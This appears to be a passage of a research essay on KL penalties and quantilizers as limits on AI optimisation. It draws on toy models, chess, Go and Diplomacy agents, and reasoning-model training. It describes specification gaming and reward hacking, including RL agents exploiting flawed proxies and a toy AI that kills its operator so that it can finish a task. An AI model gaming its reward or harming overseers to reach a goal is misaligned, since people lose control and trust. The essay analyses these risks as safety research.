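This limit is known in advance only if β stays fixed. If a developer sets a KL budget instead, β falls until the optimiser has used up the budget. In the 1-nat example, β falls to about R/11.6, which raises the limit to roughly 105,000. Budgets like the ones Cohen and colleagues used therefore don't limit individual actions the way a fixed penalty does. Rescaling the reward, as GRPO does, can also remove the protection. When the chance of success is one in a million, rescaling widens the reward range from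 1 to 1,000.

### The usable window

Let p_u be the anchor's chance of achieving some useful result and p_c its chance of causing a catastrophe. Since making a result certain takes ln(1/p) nats, the usable window for the budget K is

$$\ln\frac{1}{p_u}\;\le\;K\;<\;\ln\frac{1}{p_c}$$

If humans achieve the useful result one time in a thousand and cause the catastrophe one time in a billion, the window runs from 6.9 to 20.7 nats. The window exists only if the catastrophe is rarer than the result, and each factor of ten between their probabilities widens it by 2.3 nats.

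With an average budget, staying inside the window means only that the catastrophe isn't certain. At 6.9 nats, the very bottom of this window, an optimiser could still cause the catastrophe 36.5 per cent of the time if that was what paid. A quantilizer with the same divergence causes it at most one time in a million. In general, a quantilizer that is just loose enough to achieve the useful result every time has a worst-case catastrophe rate of p_c/p_u. For a catastrophe that humans cause one time in a billion, this gives:

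| How often humans achieve the useful result | Nats needed for certain success | Quantilizer's worst-case catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | No guarantee |

A developer who accepts a one-in-a-million risk can use this quantilizer only for results that humans achieve at least one time in a thousand. The guarantee weakens as the results become more superhuman. These are worst cases, in which the catastrophe scores well enough to land in the top fraction q. If it scores badly, the quantilizer discards it.

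On longer tasks, there can be no constraint loose enough for the AI to be skilled but tight enough for it to be safe. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) shows how, using a toy model in which an AI builds a tower of N bricks next to a human operator. At each step, the anchor has a 1/4 chance of placing a normal brick, a 1/4 chance of placing a wobbly brick, and a one-in-10²⁰ chance of pressing a button that kills the operator and places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. The AI samples from the anchor's plans that produce a finished tower, as a quantilizer would.

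If wobbly bricks do no damage, killing the operator brings little advantage and remains unlikely until the tower has about 10²⁰ bricks. The result changes if the operator knocks over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, every brick must then be normal, and each added brick makes finishing the tower four times less likely. Once the operator is dead, either kind of brick will do, and each added brick makes finishing only two times less likely. Among finished towers, the odds that the operator was murdered therefore double with every brick. The chance of murder is about 4 per cent for a tower of 60 bricks and 98 per cent for one of 70. For a tower of 1,000 bricks to be safe, the anchor's chance of pressing the button would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Kwa calls impossible.

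Kwa says that the game's assumptions are unrealistic, and the game leaves out human oversight of the AI. But it gives a reason to expect trouble on long tasks, where many later plans that would otherwise fail become workable if the AI gains power early. The anchor's chance of a harmful success can then fall much more slowly than its chance of an honest one.

### When harm earns more than success

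How the harm grows as β falls depends on how much reward it earns. For a genuine success g and a harmful success h, dividing one probability by the other cancels Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(h)}{\pi^*(g)}=\frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(g)}\;e^{(r(h)-r(g))/\beta}$$

If a skilled behaviour and a dangerous one earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the anchor, the model of human behaviour that the constraint keeps the system close to. Loosening the constraint therefore makes both more common by the same factor.

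If a harmful success earns even slightly more reward than a genuine one, the ratio of harmful to genuine successes grows exponentially as β falls. Suppose the anchor achieves a genuine success once in a thousand attempts, with a reward of 1, and a harmful success once in a billion, with a reward of 1.1, while failures earn no reward.

| β | Genuine success | Harmful success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.2 in a million |
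| 0.1 | 96% | 3 in a million |
| 0.05 | 99.999% | 7 in a million |
| 0.02 | 99.985% | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Lowering β to about 0.05 adds a lot of skill and little danger. Lowering it further adds almost no skill and mainly increases harm. The two kinds of success become equally common when β equals the difference in reward divided by ln(p_u/p_c), which is 0.1/13.8, or about 0.007. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise in every row.

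*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of training with a checker that makes mistakes. In that model, any positive KL penalty stops the policy from collapsing entirely into bad answers, but the share of bad answers can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent as the penalty approaches zero.

One remedy is to cap the reward at the level of a genuine success, so that harmful behaviour never scores higher. Another is to combine several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining n of them shrinks the gap between the optimised policy and the one that the ideal reward would produce, in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel on average, so adding more models doesn't help if all of them overrate the same harmful answer.

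A commenter on *Explained Simply* suggested a cruder remedy, sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of from the top tenth. This would remove a catastrophe that outscores nearly everything else, but it would also remove the best genuine results. Another commenter doubted it would help much in practice because they expected the lower band to contain bad actions too.

### When quantilizing beats imitating or optimising

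Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out, then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance. The demonstrations provide the only information about the hidden part. Its average under human behaviour is at least −k, because a good teacher may forget to mention a rule but will mostly follow it. The best strategy depends on how large the hidden part can be for a single action.

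| Hidden part of performance | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, but can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing | Average proxy reward of the top fraction q, minus k/q, minus c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, but can be arbitrarily good | Imitating or optimising | Average proxy reward of the demonstrations minus k, or highest possible proxy reward minus c |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Average proxy reward of the demonstrations minus k |

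In the top row, the right q balances skill against hidden harm. Suppose c is zero, k is 1 point, and the proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Relative to the demonstrations' average proxy score, imitation guarantees at least −1. Picking from the top fifth guarantees at least +9, because the proxy score rises by 14 and the hidden loss is at most 5. Picking from the top hundredth guarantees only −73, because the proxy score rises by 27 but the hidden loss could reach 100. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the best choice would be to discard only the worst fifth of the demonstrations.

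When the possible loss on any action is limited, a compromise between imitating and optimising can't have a better guarantee than the better of the two, so the designer should pick whichever is better for the given k and c. When an action's hidden loss or benefit has no limit, any departure from the demonstrations could be disastrous. The new policy might more often take an action with a huge hidden loss and less often take one with a huge hidden benefit. In the demonstrations the two cancel out, so nothing looks wrong.

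MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. This may well be the case for an autonomous agent with large effects on the world, and then only imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizing is best suited to narrower tasks, where an action's true value can be much lower than its proxy value but not much higher.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In a version of Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In a version of Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. The third task is the Atari game Video Pinball, where a player can raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Carey collected 901 human demonstrations for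 Mountain Car and 3,835 for Hopper, and took 380 for Video Pinball from an existing dataset. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward failed in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in every task, but they rarely beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results.

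The results also don't follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The top hundredth of 380 pinball games is only about four games to learn from. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to demonstrations prevents crude exploitation of a proxy, but weak evidence that quantilizing adds skill.

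### Is a more powerful quantilizer always more dangerous?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that a quantilizer offers little beyond the model it samples from, and that it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. A model that imitates good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Filtering its outputs harder for good results means accepting actions it was less likely to take, which weakens the safety guarantee. Jermyn adds that picking the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples, so a developer might do better to use the computing power for a larger model.

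A commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an unconstrained optimiser, not safer than the model they sample from, and only when that model is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off to be "pretty unimportant" compared with the danger that the original model was unsafe to begin with, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered outputs might avoid the need for repeated sampling.

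Jermyn is right about the worst case. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 can make a rare success ten times more likely, and it raises the limit on harm by the same factor. But the same increase can make a success certain while leaving a catastrophe very unlikely. If humans achieve a result one time in a thousand and cause a catastrophe one time in 10¹⁵, making the result certain raises the risk of catastrophe to at most one in 10¹², which most people would accept. With a trusted anchor, the disagreement is therefore about how much rarer catastrophes are than the results people want, which varies by task.

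LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists another argument, from 2021, that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits, or 20 bits when q is one in a million. In a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the anchor, about one in a million is in the top millionth, so an optimiser can usually identify one with a number of roughly 20 bits. An optimiser that can send 20 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the list, therefore scores at least as well as the quantilizer. If the converse also holds, anyone who would not trust a superintelligence to send a 20-bit message should not trust this quantilizer either.

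The converse holds only if the anchor gives every short message a reasonable probability, as random typing would. Random typing produces any particular 20-bit message about one time in a million, so the quantilizer can find the best one. But a trusted human might send a harmful 20-bit message only one time in 10³⁰. A quantilizer with q at one in a million would then send it at most one time in 10²⁴, while an optimiser free to choose its 20 bits would send it every time if it scored best.

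## What do game-playing systems show about strength and human-likeness?

Games give the clearest measure of what a system loses by staying close to human play. Match results measure its strength, and records of human games show how often it picks the same move as a person. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess because programs had clearly surpassed people by 2005, people played over a billion games online in 2019, and ratings accurately measure each player's skill. The reward is also exact, since the designers want the system to win, so games show the loss of capability without the errors of a proxy reward.

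The usual measure of human-likeness is accuracy, the share of positions in which the system's top-ranked move is the one the person played. It is cruder than KL divergence because it treats all mismatches alike. Two systems that each match the person in half of all positions have the same accuracy, even if one plays people's second choice in the other half and the other plays moves nobody would consider.

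### Imitators are weaker than the players they copy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a chess system with a neural network based on AlphaZero's, but trained it to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They built nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900 on Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500. They trained each version on 12 million games. The most accurate version matched 52.9 per cent of human moves. Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, matched between 33 and 41 per cent, and Leela, an open-source copy of AlphaZero, at most 46 per cent.

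Weakening a chess program did not make it play more like a human. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far ahead Stockfish could look, the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. Leela's accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 26 per cent for an early, weak version to 46 per cent for a very strong one. Strength and human-likeness can rise together because people and machines both find the obvious good moves, such as recapturing a piece.

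Maia's moves are more human than the other programs' moves, but it plays worse than the strong players it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, although some of the weakest versions outperform the players they were trained on. Go networks trained on top experts' games had likewise reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

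The shortfall probably arises because strong players calculate. They try out a move in their heads, imagine the reply and change their minds, whereas Maia picks a move in one step from learned patterns. The shortfall is smallest in the fastest games, where people have little time to calculate and rely more on intuition.

More recent work has improved the predictions, which makes for a better anchor. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. It predicts human moves better than the original Maia, most clearly when those moves are mistakes. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treats Maia as the state of the art and reports a 25 per cent improvement.

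### Learning without human games

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at Go. Google's announcement, *AlphaGo*, describes how DeepMind trained a network on 30 million expert moves until it predicted 57 per cent of them, then improved the program by having it play against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on human games.

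| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting professional moves than a network trained on human games, but it beat the player using that network within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations.

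The accuracy figures may overstate how human-like AlphaGo Zero's play was in those matches. They measure the network's first choice, without any look-ahead, but in the matches AlphaGo Zero combined the network with a search through possible continuations. Search raised the larger network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

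Human data did not prevent superhuman play. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat it 89–11. Unlike Maia's training, the training for these programs rewarded winning and did not penalise departures from human play.

### The price of move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo startled commentators with move 37. Google reported afterwards that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move, and Google Arts & Culture attributes this figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. The figure estimates how unusual a superhuman move was, which accuracy does not show.

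A policy that always plays such a move in that position diverges from human play by ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Playing it half the time reduces the divergence to 3.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues set two budgets for a conversation, the tighter of which was 10 nats. Applied to a whole game, that budget would cover one such move and leave 0.8 nats for all the other moves.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of AlphaGo's model of human players, though a tenfold error in the move's probability would change the required KL divergence by only 2.3 nats. The Google Arts & Culture account also says that no experienced player would ever have chosen the move, and if that were literally true, no finite KL limit would allow it.

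People also sometimes find moves this rare. Google gives the same odds for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him his only game of the match. A KL constraint would penalise that move as much as AlphaGo's.

### Search that stays near human play

Jacob and colleagues tested whether a system could play better than Maia without becoming less human-like. They added a search that examines 50 continuations before each move. At every step, the search follows the move with the highest sum of its estimated value and a bonus proportional to the probability that Maia gives it. The bonus shrinks each time the search returns to the same move. With a large bonus, the system plays almost exactly like Maia, and with a small one, it plays whichever move seems most likely to win.

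Earlier work showed that this kind of search approximately maximises expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from an anchor, which here is Maia. The bonus setting can therefore be converted into a penalty strength, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The results below are for the version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999.

| Approximate penalty per nat | Human moves predicted | Cross-entropy | Score against Maia alone |
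|---|---|---|---|
| Maia alone | 53.2% | 1.440 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72% |
| 0.71 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 80% |
| 0.29 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88% |
| 0.14 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92% |
| 0.07 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94% |

As the penalty fell to 0.29, the system became both stronger and more human-like. At 0.14 it scored 92 per cent against Maia and still predicted people's moves more accurately than Maia. Only the loosest setting reduced accuracy overall, by 1.4 points, while raising the score by two points.

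Cross-entropy is a stricter test than accuracy because it depends on the probability the system gives to every move people played. Lower is better, and a difference in cross-entropy equals a difference in KL(humans || policy). On this measure, the system at 0.14 was no closer to people than Maia alone, and at 0.07 it was about 0.09 nats per move further away. The strength gained without loss of human-likeness is therefore smaller than it appears from accuracy, but it still includes the gain at the setting that scored 88 per cent.

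The pattern was the same in Go. Accuracy in predicting professionals' moves rose from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent and then fell to 57.1. A setting that scored 95 per cent against the imitator still predicted the moves slightly better than the imitator did. KataGo, a leading Go program that learns from self-play without a constraint to stay close to human play, predicted only 35 to 43 per cent of them.

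McIlroy-Young and colleagues had instead found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 points worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier test's settings, which came from a standard chess program and gave the human anchor less weight. Their results also support the idea that search supplies the calculation Maia lacks. With the best setting, search improved prediction accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for those around 1900. Among the stronger players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games, where people have longer to think.

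These results are weaker evidence about a safety constraint than they might seem, because the search penalises KL(anchor || new policy), which barely discourages the new policy from often playing moves that the anchor rarely plays. Suppose a move like AlphaGo's move 37 has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the anchor, and the alternatives are all as good as each other. At a penalty weight of 0.29, the search-style optimum plays the rare move half the time if it raises the chance of winning by 29 percentage points. With the more cautious order, KL(new policy || anchor), the optimum at the same weight would play it only about 10 per cent of the time, even if it won for certain and every alternative lost. A penalty in the cautious order would have to be much weaker to allow such moves often.

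### Why the trade-off begins at human strength

The formula for the optimal policy π* explains why a looser penalty can first make a system more human and then less so. Write h for the way people really play, as opposed to the anchor π₀ that imitates them. The divergence of people from the optimised policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_h[r]}{\beta}+\ln Z$$

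Loosening the penalty means raising 1/β. The slope of this expression with respect to 1/β is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_h[r]$$

which is the optimised policy's average reward minus the average reward of human play. If the imitator is weaker than the people it copies, the slope starts out negative, so a looser penalty brings the policy closer to them. The slope reaches zero when the policy plays as well as they do. After that, every further improvement takes it away from human play.

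Playing slightly better than humans requires little divergence from human play, because the curve of divergence against strength is nearly flat around its lowest point, at human strength. This is a reason to expect modestly superhuman play to remain quite human and strongly superhuman play to look increasingly strange.

The chess results roughly fit the derivation. Cross-entropy was lowest at the setting that scored 88 per cent against Maia, which corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. Since Maia was hundreds of points weaker than the players it was trained on, that setting may have brought the system close to their level. Jacob and colleagues did not play it against people, so this is unconfirmed. The derivation also assumes the cautious order of KL and judges moves by the system's own estimates of their value. If those estimates are poor, or if the imitator already plays as well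 as its demonstrators, the system may not be able to get stronger without becoming less human-like.

The experiments therefore do not show how far a system can surpass human play under a tight constraint. They show that a KL penalty can make a weak imitation of human play stronger without making it less human-like. This is useful, but AlphaGo Zero achieved much more without a KL penalty.

### When the other players are human

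In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, the strength of a move can depend on whether other players understand it. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and each can order units to support another player's attack or defence. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal alliances through their moves, and a player whose signals nobody recognises will struggle to find allies.

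Jacob and colleagues adapted their method to this game and called the new version piKL. For each player, the system takes up to 30 likely sets of orders from a network trained on human games. It then simulates the turn repeatedly, shifting each player's probabilities towards orders that score well against the other players' orders. A penalty discourages it from moving away from the network's policy, and this time the penalty uses the cautious order of KL.

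With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitator. With a penalty of 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy. A mild constraint towards human play therefore made the system slightly stronger, although the unpenalised search was already partly human because it chose from orders to which the human-trained network gave high probability. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, a constraint towards human play also produced much stronger play than imitation without making the predictions worse.

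*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding test, in which Meta AI's Diplodocus was trained through self-play with a fixed human anchor. During training, the system treats each player as one of two types, one that follows the anchor closely and one that gives more weight to the score. It works out what each type would do, plays the turn, and uses the results to improve its estimates of which orders and positions are good. In real games, it allows for four types of player, from closely anchored to barely anchored, but chooses its own orders with a very weak penalty for departing from the anchor.

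The team entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-Low trained with a weaker minimum penalty than Diplodocus-High. The other two agents were BRBot, which learned to score as well as possible against imitations of human players, and DORA, which learned entirely from self-play. Each agent played 50 games against six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which one. An equal share of the points would be 14.3 per cent.

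| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking uses Elo ratings and includes everyone who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. In a larger set of games among AI agents, the two Diplodocus versions scored 28 and 29 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13, each with an error of about one point.

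DORA's failure with human players is the clearest result. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, and it did very well in the full game against copies of itself. But in games with people, it scored slightly less than an equal share. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", and another that it had "a habit of annoying many players". All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, though one of them rated Diplodocus-Low as very weak.

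The Diplomacy agent DNVI began by imitating human players, but it drifted away from human conventions when it trained by self-play without an anchor. It scored 15 per cent among the AI agents. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human orders accurately as its score rose. In chess and Go, stronger versions of the self-taught programs Leela and AlphaGo Zero were closer to human play. Unlike in those games, good moves in Diplomacy depend on customs as well as rules, and nothing in self-play leads an agent to rediscover those customs.

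Human-likeness is therefore part of performance in cooperative tasks, but predicting people well is different from acting as they would. BRBot had no penalty on its own actions and still came sixth, because it had learned how people respond. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own orders with a penalty of 0.0001 per nat, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. A departure of 10 nats, slightly larger than that of move 37, would incur a penalty of a thousandth of a point. Such a weak penalty puts no useful limit on rare actions, so the tournament is evidence for learning from human behaviour but not for tightly constraining a system's own actions.

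Driving combines both kinds of task. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' conventions rather than a solution it found through self-play. Even an excellent rule for who goes first could cause a crash if no other driver knew it. A human anchor should reduce the car's performance little there and may even improve it. The anchor would be more likely to limit performance in an emergency, where the best manoeuvre could be one that human drivers are too slow to attempt.

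## Has staying close to the base model held language models back?

Staying close to the base model has probably not held language models back much, at least in the training that has made them good at mathematics and programming. Developers often use a very weak KL penalty or none in that training. The trained models still seem to inherit limits from their base models, but most of the evidence suggests that this is because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers a model produces during training, rather than because of a KL penalty.

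### A penalty that has grown weaker

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, which an optimiser can learn to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that part of the aim is to keep the language model near its starting point. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and their training instead uses a program to check the final answer. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives the optimiser less to exploit, and a good chain of thought may look quite unlike the base model's usual output.

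Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, with β at 0.001. Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, far above the average human contestant's score. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that thousands of steps can take a model far from its first reference, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

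A β of 0.001 barely penalises rare solutions. An answer a million times rarer than the usual one becomes the more likely of the two if its reward is just 0.014 higher, and the reward for a correct answer is 1.

The total KL penalty can become large when answers are long. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and diverges from its reference by an average of 0.1 nats per token, mostly because its style has changed. The total divergence is 1,000 nats, so with β set to 0.001 the penalty is one point, as much as a correct answer earns. Even a tiny β can therefore hold a model back if the reference stays fixed, although hardly any of the divergence has to do with finding the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* raises a related concern about PPO, an older algorithm that subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. Because these penalties add up, they may discourage long answers.

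*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on prolonged training, describes the KL term growing until it dominates the training objective and the model nearly stops changing. NVIDIA resets the reference to a recent version of the model and restarts the optimiser's state at the same time, so the benefit may not come from the new reference alone. NVIDIA kept the penalty because it was the most reliable way to stop the model's outputs from becoming too uniform.

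Resetting the reference loosens the constraint much more than β suggests. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses what happens when the best policy from each round becomes the reference for the next and β stays the same. Each round multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) again, so m rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/m. For a task that the original anchor solves one time in a million, with β at 0.2, the results are:

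| Round | Success rate | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

By the fourth round, the policy is very far from the original reference model, even though it is very close to the latest one. Real training doesn't reach the optimum before the reference is replaced, but DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference about 25 times, so the penalty barely limited how far the model could end up from its base model.

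DAPO drops the KL term on the grounds that a reasoning model can diverge far from the initial model during training, so the restriction "is not necessary". With a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, DAPO scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47 per cent for DeepSeek's method on the same model, and needed half as many training steps. This does not show that removing the penalty helped, because the paper adds its improvements one at a time, raising the score from 30 to 50, and removing the KL term is not one of them. Later papers have adopted the same objective, including *UloRL* (2025), on very long answers, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026).

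Even without a KL term, these algorithms limit how much each update can change the model. Under the usual setting, a token's probability can rise by at most a factor of 1.2 in one round, for example from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. DAPO raised the factor to 1.28 because the limit was holding back rare tokens. In one stage of training R1, DeepSeek allowed a factor of 11 after finding that tight limits made the model worse. But these limits apply to the change from the previous version, so they limit how fast the model changes, but not how far it can move from the base model. At a factor of 1.2, a token can rise from 1 to 90 per cent in about 25 rounds.

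DeepSeek's work gives some evidence that making a model reason like a human can lower its performance. Guo and colleagues argue that teaching models to copy human reasoning caps their performance at the level of the examples. R1-Zero's own reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so they began R1's training with thousands of examples in a conversational, human style. An early version of R1 scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME 2024, which they attribute to the small number of examples. Further training raised the score to 74.0 per cent, and the finished R1 reached 79.8 per cent, slightly above R1-Zero. A reward for sticking to one language also lowered performance slightly. Making the reasoning readable therefore seems to have reduced performance modestly and mostly temporarily, though the reduction came from imitation rather than a KL penalty.

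### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

The best-known evidence that base models limit the models trained from them is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each gets.

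The mathematics experiments covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions of each that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest.

The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in mathematics problems that include images. A model trained with DAPO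 was also well ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 at first, but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

The base model and its trained version mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. The base model also gave the trained model's answers a fairly high probability, although this check covered only two problems.

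To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on another 821.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
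| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but slowly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. This narrowing is less universal than the main result suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms early in training, all six scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Three of the six also scored higher than the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems.

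The trained models also fall well short of what their base models make possible. The base model could solve about 69 per cent of the test problems within 256 attempts, but the best of the six algorithms reached 28 per cent with one attempt. For these models, the range of problems the base model could solve was not yet the main obstacle to better performance with one attempt.

### What many attempts can reveal

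If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92 per cent when p is 1 per cent and 23 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the latter rises to 64 per cent. Pass@k therefore detects abilities that are too rare to show up in ordinary use.

Pass@k cannot show that an ability is absent. If a model fails 256 times, the 95 per cent upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is still about 1.2 per cent, and after 1,024 failures it is about 0.3 per cent. When a trained model seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem, its correct solutions may only have become rarer. Pass@k also cannot show that a base model contains every solution a trained model finds, since different solutions can lead to the same answer.

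Another difficulty is that a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Guessing is therefore not the main explanation, although the AIME check covered only six problems.

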